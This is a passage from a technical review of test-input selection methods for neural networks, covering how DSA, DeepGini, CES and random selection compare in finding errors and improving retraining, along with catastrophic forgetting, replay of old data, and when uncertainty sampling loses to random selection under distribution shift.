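These large differences support the idea that the groups capture something real about the errors. But Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that each group represents a unique fault. Retraining on one group also corrected about a fifth of the errors in other groups on the digits, and about a third on the apps. Inputs within a group resemble each other by construction, so a network would probably improve most on the group it was retrained on even if the boundaries between groups were somewhat arbitrary. The test also covers only inputs that the network had got wrong, so it cannot show whether retraining made any correct answers wrong.

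Counting faults instead of errors shrinks DSA's advantage over random selection. Across the classification settings, DSA finds nearly seven times as many errors but fewer than four times as many faults (10.2 versus 2.7). On one set of ordinary film reviews, DSA's 119 errors fell into an average of 2.5 groups, while random selection's 18 errors fell into 3.75. With larger budgets of 500 to 1,000 reviews, DSA found 610 errors in about 3 groups, while DAT found 193 errors in about 17 groups.

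The fault counts contain some mistakes. For one Android network, Zhang and colleagues list 5.25 faults for STD alongside zero errors, which is impossible under their definition. They also report the same 15 fault counts for two different film-review settings. The broad contrast between errors and faults still holds despite these mistakes, but small differences in fault counts are weak evidence.

Even a perfect count of faults would not measure how useful the labels are for retraining. One label is enough to detect a fault in the fogged camera, but a network may need many more examples to learn what animals look like through fog. Zhang and colleagues retrained on most of a group rather than one member. Inputs that seem redundant to a tester may therefore be useful for training, and a method that picks exactly one input per fault could leave the network with too little to learn from.

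### Why error-rich sets misstate accuracy

Error-rich sets also underestimate accuracy, because they contain a larger share of errors than the pool does. The network's true accuracy on the 2019 Android data was 96.4 per cent. DSA's set gives an estimate of zero, because the network misclassifies every input in it. DeepGini's set has about 46 errors among 125 apps, which gives an estimate of about 63 per cent. The random set has 5 errors, which gives an estimate of about 96 per cent.

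Random selection had the lowest average error for classification, at 1.97 points. STD and geometric diversity came close, at 2.16 and 2.19. None of the four methods designed specifically to estimate accuracy (CES, PACE, DeepReduce and DeepEST) beat random selection on average.

DeepEST's error of 22.7 points may be larger than it would be with a weighted estimate. DeepEST samples likely errors more often than other inputs, but weighting can correct this bias if each input's chance of selection is known. An input that was twice as likely to be picked counts half as much. Zhang and colleagues' figures match an unweighted count, which suggests that they didn't apply this correction. Weighting can't correct the sets from DSA or DeepGini, because both methods always take the top of a ranking, so most candidates have no chance of selection.

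CES's performance also depends on which hidden layer's activations it uses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared CES with random selection and PACE, using activations from each of a network's last three hidden layers. With the second-last layer, CES came first in 44 per cent of comparisons and random selection in 38 per cent. The two tied with the last layer, and CES did worse than random selection with the third-last. The best layer varied between networks, and a team without labels would have no easy way to find it.

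### Inputs made to mislead the methods

The same 2023 study by Hu and colleagues directly tested the link between uncertainty and error. Using five image collections and two networks for each, they created inputs on which that link fails. The networks classified some of these inputs correctly but with high uncertainty, and misclassified others with high confidence. For example, one network classified a fox as an ocelot with a probability of 0.98.

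To make these inputs, Hu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which alters many copies of an image, keeps promising ones, combines them and repeats. The alterations changed brightness or contrast, or added blur or noise, within a set limit. For the handwritten digits, an image counted as uncertain but correct if the model gave the right class the highest probability, but that probability was at most 0.5 and at most 0.01 above the second class's. An image counted as a confident error if the model gave a wrong class a probability above 0.95.

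They then added enough of these images to the ordinary test data to fill the labelling budget, which was 10 per cent of the original number of images. A method that ranks purely by uncertainty could therefore use its whole budget on images that the network already classified correctly. For retraining, they split the data into a candidate set and a separate test set, and trained on the selected images together with the original training data.

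The results below are averages over all ten networks. Each percentage is the number of errors a method found divided by the most it could have found within its budget. PRIMA alters both the inputs and the network, and learns from the effects which inputs are likely to cause errors. ATS (adaptive test selection) selects inputs with varied patterns in their three highest class probabilities.

| Method | Errors found, ordinary data | Errors found, uncertain correct images added | Accuracy change, ordinary data | Accuracy change, uncertain correct images added |
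|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14% | 13% | +1.62 | −0.97 |
| DSA | 61% | 16% | +2.32 | −1.30 |
| DeepGini | 69% | 14% | +4.04 | +0.29 |
| PRIMA | 55% | 30% | +1.72 | −1.91 |
| ATS | 67% | 39% | +2.74 | +0.90 |

When Hu and colleagues added images that the model classified correctly but was uncertain about, DeepGini found hardly more errors than random selection. The way they made the images almost guaranteed this result, so the experiment shows how badly the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail on natural data.

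PRIMA found about four times as many errors as random selection on ordinary data, but its gain from retraining was practically the same. After the uncertain correct images were added, PRIMA found more than twice as many errors as DeepGini but lost 1.91 points after retraining, while DeepGini gained 0.29. So a method that finds more errors does not necessarily choose better training data. A correctly classified image close to a decision boundary may still help the network place that boundary.

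Hu and colleagues report that accuracy fell for 55 of 80 retrained networks when the data contained uncertain correct images, which the original network had, by design, classified correctly by a tiny margin. The test set also contained such images. Retraining could not improve accuracy on them, because all were already classified correctly, but a small shift in a decision boundary could turn some of them into errors. Some loss on these images was therefore likely whichever inputs the methods had chosen.

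DeepGini found none of the confident errors. DSA can in principle detect them, but it found only 9 per cent, the same as random selection. Retraining still helped when confident errors were present, although less than on ordinary data. DeepGini gained 2.29 points, random selection 0.54 and DSA 0.32.

### When it makes sense to look for errors

Hu and colleagues' results on ordinary data are good evidence for uncertainty methods. DeepGini gained 4.04 points on average, about two and a half times as much as random selection, and two other uncertainty methods did almost as well. The difference was greatest for a network classifying small photographs into 100 classes, where DeepGini gained 8.76 points and random selection gained 0.68.

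On ordinary digits, this conflicts with the 2026 benchmark, where random selection gained slightly more than DeepGini with all three networks. Hu and colleagues used a separate test set and a larger budget, while Zhang and colleagues tested on the unselected candidates, which excluded the errors DeepGini had found. These differences could explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

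The papers that introduced DeepGini, DSA and MCP also reported gains from retraining. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) tried a method that ranks adversarial inputs by how likely they are to expose errors. After holding back 10 per cent of the inputs for testing, the study retrained networks on the highest-ranked of the rest. The method usually raised accuracy more than the alternatives did, but random selection sometimes beat every other method.

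Error exposure and retraining gains were more closely linked for the steering networks. Neuron coverage, a simpler relative of KMNC, exposed the most errors, 66 on average, and its average retraining gain of 4.6 points was close to the best, PACE's 5.25. However, a single adversarial setting accounted for most of both neuron coverage averages.

Finding errors also helps engineers diagnose faults, even if the errors are never used for training. An engineer who wants to know whether a network confuses pedestrians with signposts needs to see examples. If the network is 99 per cent accurate, labelling 125 random inputs would reveal only one or two errors, too few to show a pattern. DSA found about 60 errors on the most accurate digit network, spread over about 12 groups. The engineer could study those groups, trace a fault to a bad sensor or a gap in the training data, and collect new examples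 to fix it.

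## Should the network be retrained on the new labels alone or with its old training data?

The network can be trained further on the newly labelled inputs alone (new-data-only retraining) or on those inputs together with its original training data (mixed retraining). The papers that introduced DSA and MCP used new-data-only retraining and the DeepGini paper used mixed retraining, so a difference between their results could come from the retraining rather than the selection. Hu and colleagues compared the two modes directly in 2022. Mixed retraining kept almost all of the network's accuracy on old data, and usually lost little or no accuracy on new data compared with new-data-only retraining.

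### How new training damages old knowledge

A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. During training, software computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are on the current examples, and moves the weights a small step of size η in the opposite direction. If all the current examples are new, the step takes no account of the old ones. Its effect on the loss for old data is roughly:

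> change in L_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The step improves predictions on both kinds of data when the two gradients point in similar directions, but it raises the loss on the old data when they conflict. For example, training on 300 photographs from a dry site with many foxes may push a classifier towards "gray fox" for any brown blur, including ocelots that it used to recognise at the old camera traps. Researchers call this loss of earlier accuracy catastrophic forgetting.

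*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting more broadly, as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data. In its example, a small network trains first on points on the left of a graph and then on points on the right. The second round of training distorts its predictions on the left. Adding a penalty for changing the old predictions preserves them, and the network still fits the new points.

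Mixed retraining has a similar effect without a separate penalty. If a share p of the training examples is old, the network minimises:

> L = (1 − p) L_new + p L_old

Any step that damages the old predictions now raises part of the loss. Machine-learning researchers call this use of old examples replay.

### The 2022 experiment

Hu and colleagues used five data sets and trained two networks on each:

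| Data | Networks | Candidates | OOD data | Retraining epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-5 | 10,000 | Eight kinds of altered image | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | LeNet-1, LeNet-5 | 10,000 | Eight kinds of altered image | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | ResNet-20, NiN | 10,000 | Eight kinds of altered image | 10 |
| IMDb, film reviews | LSTM, GRU | 5,000 | Customer reviews and other film reviews | 5 |
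| Newsgroups, messages | Two fully connected networks | 4,000 | Ten other discussion groups | 5 |

The eight image shifts, which included two adversarial attacks, were synthetic. To check that they changed the data distribution, Hu and colleagues ran an OOD detector, a model that scores how unfamiliar an input is. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare its scores on different sets of images. The divergence was at most 0.07 between the training images and ordinary test images, and at least 0.21 between the training images and altered ones. The text shifts were natural, since the OOD reviews and messages came from real people writing elsewhere.

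For each network, Hu and colleagues built eleven candidate sets, with OOD shares ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. They used each of six selection methods (random, entropy, DeepGini, MCP, CES and DSA) to choose 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the candidates for retraining. For comparison, they also retrained on the whole candidate set. They repeated every experiment five times.

The reported total is 71,280 retrained networks, 66,000 for images and 5,280 for text. The formula for this total does not count the two retraining modes separately, so if every combination ran in both, the real number was about twice as large.

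Mixed retraining also involves much more training. The digit networks had about 50,000 original training images, and a 10 per cent budget added 1,000 new ones, so about 98 per cent of a mixed retraining set was old. Both modes use each new image five times, but mixed retraining also uses each old image five times, which takes about fifty times as much computation.

### What each mode gains and loses

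Hu and colleagues compared the two retraining modes across 550 cases (ten networks, eleven mixtures and five budgets), averaging over the selection methods. Mixed retraining gave higher accuracy on the original test data in 512 cases. Retraining on the new data alone gave higher accuracy on the new test data in only 153 cases, mostly where the OOD share was high.

These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over all ten networks with a 10 per cent budget:

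| OOD share | New data only: new test data | New data only: old test data | Mixed: new test data | Mixed: old test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +29.68 | −27.40 | +25.89 | −0.01 |
| 90% | +24.44 | −18.10 | +22.21 | +0.10 |
| 80% | +19.56 | −14.81 | +19.10 | +0.15 |
| 70% | +14.93 | −11.72 | +16.20 | +0.22 |
| 50% | +7.86 | −8.07 | +10.94 | +0.36 |
| 10% | −0.16 | −1.83 | +2.14 | +0.64 |

With a fully OOD pool, retraining on the new labels alone scores 3.79 points higher on new data and 27.39 points lower on old data than retraining with the old data included. If every future input matters equally, leaving out the old data is better overall only when more than about 88 per cent of future inputs resemble the new data. A reserve that has taken down all its old cameras might leave out the old data, but one that still runs a quarter of them should include it.

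Hu and colleagues write that retraining on the new labels alone gained 48.46 points and lost 29.84 at the 10 per cent budget, but their tables list those figures under the 100 per cent budget, where people have labelled every candidate. At that budget, mixed retraining gained 47.77 points and lost 0.32, so leaving out the old data has almost no advantage when labels are plentiful.

Retraining on the new labels alone is clearly better on new data than retraining with the old training data included only when the OOD share is at least 90 per cent. Hu and colleagues put the threshold at 80 per cent, but at that share retraining on the new labels alone does slightly worse with budgets of 1 and 3 per cent, and leads by less than half a point with budgets of 5 and 10 per cent.

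This threshold is a poor measure of how well each mode learns unfamiliar inputs, because the new test data contain the same share of familiar inputs as the pool. At an OOD share of 50 per cent, new-data-only retraining lost 8.07 points on the familiar half, so its average gain of 7.86 implies a gain of about 23.8 points on the unfamiliar half. The same calculation for mixed retraining gives about 21.5. With a 10 per cent budget, new-data-only retraining therefore improved the networks slightly more on the OOD inputs, but forgetting on the familiar inputs cancelled the benefit.

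Results also differ widely between data sets. The two Newsgroups networks lost 67.55 and 63.77 points on old data with a fully OOD pool and a 10 per cent budget. The pool contained only new topics, so the networks were retrained without examples of the ten old ones and largely stopped recognising them. Excluding Newsgroups reduces the average loss on old data from 27.4 points to 17.8. The film-review networks lost only 2.13 and 4.36 points on old data, but they gained at most 1.5 points on new data in either mode.

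Retraining on new data alone can lower accuracy even without distribution shift. When every candidate was in-distribution, this approach with a 10 per cent budget lowered accuracy by 0.80 points on average, and by more than 7 points for NiN, one of the photograph networks. Retraining on the entire in-distribution pool raised average accuracy by 1.12 points. The likely problem is that the small retraining set was full of unusual inputs, which most of the selection methods are designed to pick.

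After this comparison, Hu and colleagues used only mixed retraining. They also stopped reporting accuracy on old data, because mixed retraining had hardly changed it.

### Android apps and steering angles

The 2026 benchmark supports the recommendation less clearly. Zhang and colleagues compared the two modes on Android apps and road images, again averaging over selection methods. Mixed retraining was better in 20 of 32 driving cases, but retraining on new data alone was better in 25 of 28 Android cases, by an average of 0.95 points.

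On the driving data, mixed retraining raised accuracy by an average of 3.72 points, about 2.06 points more than retraining on new data alone. (The paper's summary gives the difference as 3.06.) That lead comes entirely from the adversarial images, where mixed retraining gained about 28 points and new-data-only retraining about 8. In the other seven driving settings, new-data-only retraining gained more on average, 0.78 points compared with 0.27 for mixed retraining.

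Zhang and colleagues attribute the Android result to the form of the data. They represent each app with 10,000 binary features, about 99 per cent of which are zero, and a small change in this sparse pattern can turn a harmless app into a malicious one. They argue that retraining on the new data alone lets the network rely on the few features that matter in the new apps. Road images, by contrast, are dense, with meaningful values in every pixel, and keeping the old images in the training data preserves a wide range of visual contexts.

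Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Besides sparsity, the two data sets differ in task (one is classification, the other regression), network and shift. A better test would be to describe the same apps with dense features and compare the two retraining modes again. For digits and film reviews, they adopted mixed retraining on Hu and colleagues' advice, without comparing the modes. They still recommend retraining on new data alone for sparse data and mixed retraining for dense images and text.

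On the 2018 and 2019 Android apps, average accuracy fell in both modes at every budget, and it fell further with mixed retraining in seven of eight comparisons. This weakens the explanation that the heavy losses on those apps came from retraining without old data to keep the network's answers stable. These averages cover all the selection methods, though, so old data may still have helped with the sets that DSA chose.

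The benchmark also does not measure forgetting separately. In the shifted settings, its test data mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a small overall gain could hide a loss on the familiar ones.

### How much old data is enough?

Hu and colleagues compared retraining on the new labels alone with retraining on the new labels and all the old data. Their tables also contain one case in between, a candidate pool that was 90 per cent OOD and 10 per cent familiar inputs. Networks trained on every candidate in that pool lost 8.40 points on old data, compared with 29.84 when the pool was fully OOD.

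Much smaller shares can work for language models. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, retrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on specialised text, with between 0 and 5 per cent old data in the mixture. They conclude that 1 per cent is enough to prevent most forgetting. The loss on old text after retraining closely followed this formula:

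> L_old,after = L_old,before + A · D^β ÷ ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

D is the amount of new text, N is the number of parameters, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted for each kind of text. More new text increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it. Raising the replay share p has the same effect as enlarging the model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so replaying 1 per cent old data is equivalent to making the model 6.4 times as large, which cuts the middle term to about a quarter. For mathematics problems, B is 9,135, and the same 1 per cent cuts that term to about a twenty-eighth.

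Replay also helped a physics model, though less completely. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) took a model that predicted simulated water flow around a cylinder and retrained it on laboratory measurements of the same kind of flow. Its error on the simulations rose from 0.045 to 0.377, mostly in the first 20 epochs. Adding 1 per cent simulated data kept the error below 0.13, which may still be more than twice the original error.

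It is hard to predict what a network will forget. Bethune and colleagues found more forgetting when the new text was very different from the old. Mian and colleagues, studying an earlier stage of retraining, found that the model tended to forget most about the old data sets whose internal representations were most like those of the new task. They had only ten data sets, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that new data similar to the old can also cause forgetting.

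In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a language model trained on repeated solutions had 13.1 points of extra loss in later training. When old text made up 6.25 per cent of each batch, the extra loss was 1.1 points, but the paper tested this replay of old text only in the gentler version of the later training. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also reports that a small share of old data reduces the forgetting of facts. But in *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025), where image classifiers were trained on successive batches of altered pictures, stronger generalisation required storing more than half of those pictures.

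The 1 per cent rule probably does not apply to test selection. Bethune and colleagues retrained for 12,000 steps with 32 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, so 1 per cent of a full run is about 3.9 million tokens of old text. When retraining a camera-trap classifier on 1,000 new photographs, 1 per cent would be about ten old ones, too few to represent 182 classes. The number and variety of old examples must matter as well as their share. Until someone varies the share in a test-selection experiment, using all the old data is the safer choice if enough computing power is available.

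Old data can even improve performance on the new task. Bethune and colleagues found that a little old text sometimes lowered the loss on unseen new text, because it kept the model from memorising a small retraining set. *RECALL* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. After retraining on new data alone, the best version of one such model succeeded in 56.4 per cent of attempts at its old tasks but only 0.4 per cent at the new ones. Training on old and new data together improved performance on the new tasks and preserved it on the old ones.

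Mixed retraining requires access to the old data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy for forgetting but notes that the original data are rarely available for modern pretrained models. Ecologists have better access to old data because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, monitoring projects archive their labelled photographs. However, these archives do not include the data that someone else used to pretrain a downloaded model.

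For that situation, Jeon and colleagues tried averaging the weights of the original and retrained models, which requires no old data:

> θ(α) = α θ_original + (1 − α) θ_retrained

Here α is a setting between zero and one, unrelated to the constant in the scaling formula. A higher value keeps more of the original model. This correction and two others often recovered lost accuracy, but Jeon and colleagues chose the best settings using labels from the future test data. A team would have to choose α before it had those labels.

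## When does random selection beat uncertainty?

Random selection tends to beat the uncertainty methods when most of the candidate set is out-of-distribution (OOD). Hu and colleagues' 2022 study put the crossover at about 70 per cent OOD data in its image experiments. Their counts show a crossover, but its position varies widely between image collections, and the counts don't measure how much accuracy the better method gains.

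### How often each method came first

For each OOD share, Hu and colleagues compared six selection methods in 192 cases, one for each combination of six image networks, eight kinds of altered image and four labelling budgets. They used mixed retraining throughout. In each case they recorded which method gave the highest average accuracy on the new test data over five runs. If the methods were equally good, each would come first about 32 times.

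| OOD share | Entropy | DeepGini | MCP | CES | DSA | Random | Average gain, all methods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 16 | 9 | 47 | 21 | 90 | 27.7 |
| 80% | 17 | 17 | 11 | 43 | 29 | 75 | 20.4 |
| 70% | 20 | 25 | 26 | 37 | 21 | 64 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 19 | 31 | 39 | 32 | 32 | 39 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 23 | 40 | 45 | 22 | 33 | 29 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 37 | 58 | 60 | 10 | 18 | 9 | 7.4 |
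| 10% | 71 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 41 | 47 | 42 | 25 | 19 | 18 | 0.0 |

The last column gives the average gain in accuracy across all six methods and six networks with a 10 per cent budget. The row for 70 per cent adds up to 193, probably because two methods tied for first in one case.

With a fully OOD pool, random selection came first 90 times. CES, which also tries to match the make-up of the pool, followed with 47 first places, and DeepGini had 16. At an OOD share of 10 per cent, entropy came first 71 times and random selection 7 times. MCP did best in between, but less clearly than Hu and colleagues suggest. It tied with DeepGini at 40 per cent and with random selection at 60, and came third at 70, although they describe it as consistently the best method between 40 and 70 per cent.

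Counting first places puts similar methods at a disadvantage. Entropy and DeepGini usually select much the same inputs, so they split the wins when uncertainty works well. It is fairer to compare the three uncertainty methods as a group with the other three. With a fully OOD pool, the uncertainty methods won 34 cases and the others won 158. The split was 71 to 122 at 70 per cent OOD, 89 to 103 at 60 per cent and 108 to 84 at 50 per cent, so the uncertainty methods took the lead somewhere between 60 and 50 per cent.

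Random selection also does better in mixed pools than its few first places suggest. Hu and colleagues counted how often each method finished in the top three. At an OOD share of 50 per cent, random selection did so 112 times, almost as often as MCP with 116. It is a poor choice only when OOD inputs are scarce. At 10 per cent, it reached the top three 30 times, while each uncertainty method did so about 160 times.

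### How firm is the 70 per cent threshold?

Hu and colleagues write that random selection beats the other five methods in 20 of 24 comparisons when more than 70 per cent of the data are OOD. Random selection led alone in 15 of those 20 and tied for the lead in the other five. The 24 comparisons cover three image collections, four OOD shares (including 70 per cent itself) and two rankings, one based on first places and the other on top-three places. Both rankings come from the same retrained networks, so the 24 comparisons provide much less evidence than 24 independent comparisons would.

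The 192 cases overlap in a similar way. Each network contributes 32, and the four budgets for a given network and alteration start from the same weights and images. The totals combine all four budgets, so they can't show whether the threshold changes as the budget grows.

A first place also counts the same whether a method wins by ten points or by a hundredth of a point. In a fully familiar pool, the average gain from retraining was zero, so ranking first there means very little. In a fully OOD pool, the average gain was nearly 28 points, so the methods could differ widely, but the counts of first places don't show whether they did. The counts also leave out natural shifts, because the text data had too few cases to count. On the camera-trap photographs, though, random selection gained roughly seven points more on average than the uncertainty methods.

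The evidence for the threshold is weakest on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. When 70 per cent of the pool is OOD, random selection ties with DeepGini at 18 first places each. At 80 per cent it trails entropy 16 to 17, and even with a fully OOD pool it leads CES only 16 to 15 and DeepGini 16 to 14. Most of random selection's large overall lead comes from the handwritten digits and the clothing images.

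One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks coped better with the altered images in the first place. Before retraining, they classified about half of the fully OOD images correctly, compared with between 20 and 36 per cent for the digit and clothing networks. The accuracy of the original networks lines up with the crossover surprisingly well:

| Images | Lowest OOD share at which random selection won more often than any uncertainty method | Original accuracy at that share | Original accuracy at the next share down |
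|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 70% | 52% | 59% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 60% | 48% | 55% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90% | 53% | 57% |

The crossover comes at an OOD share of about 55 to about 85 per cent, depending on the collection, but in all three the original network is right a little more than half the time at that point. So the network's accuracy on the pool may be a better guide than the pool's OOD share. This pattern still needs a proper test, because it was found after the fact in only three collections, all with ten classes, and on CIFAR-10 it depends on a margin of one case.

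The 2026 benchmark gives little support to the idea that uncertainty methods beat random selection when the original network is still accurate. When Zhang and colleagues made half of each shifted pool OOD, the network was still at least 75 per cent accurate in ten of the 13 shifted classification settings. Yet random selection had a slightly higher average gain than DeepGini or entropy across the benchmark. This result isn't conclusive, because their scoring puts methods that find many errors at a disadvantage. The ranking of methods for retraining also changed considerably with the budget.

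### Why would uncertainty stop helping?

When only a few candidates are unfamiliar, an uncertainty method is useful largely because it selects them. The network's predictions tend to be uncertain on inputs it has not learned to handle, so the method ranks those inputs highly. Hu and colleagues found that entropy, DeepGini and MCP all selected a higher proportion of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than the pool contained, while random selection, CES and DSA selected roughly the same proportion as the pool.

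This advantage disappears when the whole pool is OOD, because every method then selects unfamiliar inputs. The methods differ only in which unfamiliar inputs they select, and the network's probabilities are a poor guide to that choice because they come from weights fitted to different data. Hu and colleagues argue that the network has so much to learn at this stage that it learns more from a random sample of the pool than from the most uncertain inputs.

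A small example shows how this could produce a crossover. Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of photographs from ten camera traps, and the budget is 100 labels. Random selection takes about ten photographs from each trap. The probability that it takes none from a given trap is:

> 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

The probability that random selection misses at least one of the ten traps is therefore at most about 0.0003. An uncertainty ranking can miss most of them. If two of the traps produce blurred night photographs, and at least 100 of these score higher than anything from the other eight, all the labels go to those two traps, however many times the selection is repeated.

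Now suppose that the network has yet to learn k of the ten traps. Suppose also that n labels from an unlearned trap raise accuracy there by 50 × (1 − e^(−n/10)) points, so the first few labels help most, and that labels from a trap it already handles well add nothing. Random selection puts ten labels into each trap, while the uncertainty list puts 50 into each of two unlearned ones. Averaged over the pool, the gains are:

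> random selection: (k/10) × 50 × (1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 3.2k points
>
> uncertainty list: (2/10) × 50 × (1 − e⁻⁵) ≈ 9.9 points

With two unlearned traps, the uncertainty list beats random selection by 9.9 points to 6.3. With three, the methods are almost level, and with all ten unlearned, random selection wins by 31.6 points to 9.9. These numbers are invented, so the crossover need not fall at three traps in practice. Uncertainty loses in this example only because its list spreads labels unevenly over the unlearned traps. A list that spread its labels equally would never do worse than random selection, and would do better whenever the network had already learned some of the traps.

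MCP's results fit this account. It spreads its selection over many pairs of classes, and with a fully OOD pool it finished in the top three 87 times, compared with 43 for DeepGini and 34 for entropy. CES's results are harder to explain. If a representative sample is what matters, CES should do at least as well as random selection, but it came first only about half as often. Perhaps the activations it tries to match represent unfamiliar images badly, since they come from the same network that misclassifies those images. Hu and colleagues did not test this, or separate the effect of representativeness from the other differences between the methods.

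Uncertainty can still be good at finding errors in shifted data. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* tested this on pools made up of ordinary and corrupted inputs in equal numbers, with 100 separately trained networks for each data set. It scored each ordering by how early the errors appeared, on a scale where a random order gets about 50 per cent:

| Data | DeepGini, ordinary inputs | DeepGini, half corrupted |
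|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Clothing | 86.4% | 72.4% |
| Colour photographs | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Film reviews | 73.5% | 68.9% |

Part of the decline comes from the measure itself. Even a perfect ordering scores only about 100 per cent minus half the error rate, so the best possible score falls as errors become more common. DeepGini stayed well ahead of a random order in every case. But half of each pool was ordinary data, so a method can score well just by putting the corrupted half first. The test doesn't show how well DeepGini would choose among inputs that were all corrupted.

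The same study avoided adversarial images. Many attacks change an image only until the model picks the wrong class, which leaves the top two classes nearly tied and makes the image easy for an uncertainty method to find. Two of the eight alterations in the 2022 count were adversarial attacks. They changed images by up to a set amount, so they may not have produced near ties, but they are still a weak guide to the effects of a new camera.

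### Small budgets in active learning

Researchers in active learning had already found that random selection could beat uncertainty selection when labels were very scarce. They call this the cold-start problem and often attribute it to the network's unreliable uncertainty estimates after training on a handful of examples. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) argued that the cause is more fundamental, and that small and large budgets need opposite kinds of examples.

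Their model divides the data into an easy region, with a share p of all inputs, and a hard region with the rest. The error in the easy region after x labels is E(x). In the hard region it is E(αx), where a small α means that each label there teaches less. With m labels in total, moving Δ of them from the hard region to the easy one gives an overall error of:

> p · E(pm + Δ) + (1 − p) · E(α((1 − p)m − Δ))

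Random selection corresponds to Δ = 0. Hacohen and colleagues work through an example with E(x) = e⁻ˣ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. Adding labels to the easy region lowers the overall error when:

> 0.8 · e^(−0.8m) > 0.02 · e^(−0.02m), or m < ln(40) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 4.7

The value 4.7 is in the model's own units, not images. Below it, easy examples are more useful because the network can still learn a lot from them. Above it, the network has little left to learn from easy examples, and hard ones become more useful. In this model, random selection is best only at the switching point. With a small budget, random selection is therefore better than selecting uncertain inputs, but selecting typical inputs is better than both.

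In the experiments, too, seven established active-learning methods did no better than random selection with one to ten labels per class in each round, and some did worse. Hacohen and colleagues proposed an alternative called TypiClust, which clearly beat random selection. It learns to describe the images without labels, sorts them into clusters, and selects an image from the densest part of each cluster for labelling. With only ten labelled CIFAR-10 images, and a training method that also learned from the unlabelled ones, accuracy reached 93.2 per cent, which the paper gives as a 39.4 per cent improvement on random selection.

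Hacohen and colleagues also tested whether better uncertainty scores would solve the problem. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10, with every label, and used it to judge which images were truly close calls. A second network then learned from those images, starting with ten labels and adding ten at a time. It did even worse than networks trained on images chosen using the usual uncertainty scores. The researchers suggest that the usual scores are so unreliable with this few labels that they act partly like random selection, which helps.

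This result separates two explanations for why random selection can beat uncertainty. A network's uncertainty may be wrong on unfamiliar data, but even when it is accurate, selecting the most uncertain examples can yield ones that are too hard to learn from at first. Better uncertainty estimates alone might therefore not be enough for DeepGini or entropy to beat random selection in a mostly OOD pool.

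The comparison with test selection is imperfect. A deployed network may have no labels from the new distribution, but it has learned from thousands of old ones, and much of that knowledge may carry over. The budgets also differ. The 2022 image experiments used 100 to 1,000 labels for ten classes, or 10 to 100 per class, and only the smallest budget falls in the range Hacohen and colleagues tested. They note that a "low" budget can still contain many examples when the task is complex. For example, 300 labels for 182 classes of camera-trap photographs is fewer than two per class.

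A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), presents SelectAL, a procedure meant to determine whether a project's budget is low or high. It compares a low-budget method and a high-budget method with random selection and uses the results to choose between them. Swapping in other methods of each kind did not change the choice at any budget. A reversed version of TypiClust also beat random selection on CIFAR-10 once the budget was large, as the theory predicts.

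### Inputs that the network cannot learn

An uncertain input is useful only if the network can learn from its label. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that this is often not the case in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture. They tested eight active-learning methods with five models and four data sets, and the methods did little or no better than random selection. Having too few labels at the start couldn't explain the result, because the methods still failed to beat random selection when the models began with 200,000 labelled questions.

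To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked how much probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25 to 30 per cent of the examples, the probability started low and stayed low. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture, which it could not do. Others needed outside knowledge or had several reasonable answers, as "what is on the shelf?" does when the shelf holds many things. The model was uncertain about these questions, so uncertainty methods kept selecting them, but it learned almost nothing from their labels.

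Removing the hardest half of the pool made active learning two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the unlearnable examples were the cause, but removing them is not a usable remedy, because finding them required labels for the whole pool.

A camera-trap project could have the same problem. If an animal is almost entirely behind a bush, an expert may recognise it from the previous frame, but the network cannot learn the species from a photograph that barely shows the animal. But unlearnable inputs are a less likely explanation for the 2022 results. When Hu and colleagues retrained LeNet-5 on every altered digit in a fully OOD pool, its average accuracy rose from 36.2 to 97.5 per cent, so almost all of the digits were learnable. The CIFAR-10 networks reached only 74 and 79 per cent, so more of their images may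 have been unlearnable, but random selection had its smallest lead on CIFAR-10.

### What newer studies add

Later work has found the same failure outside image classification. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) used tree-based models to predict the formation energy of chemical compounds, and chose new compounds by how uncertain the predictions were. None of the uncertainty estimates beat random selection when the unfamiliar compounds were those containing fluorine, which differed strongly from the training data. Correcting the estimates with a scaling factor hardly changed the results, as expected, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

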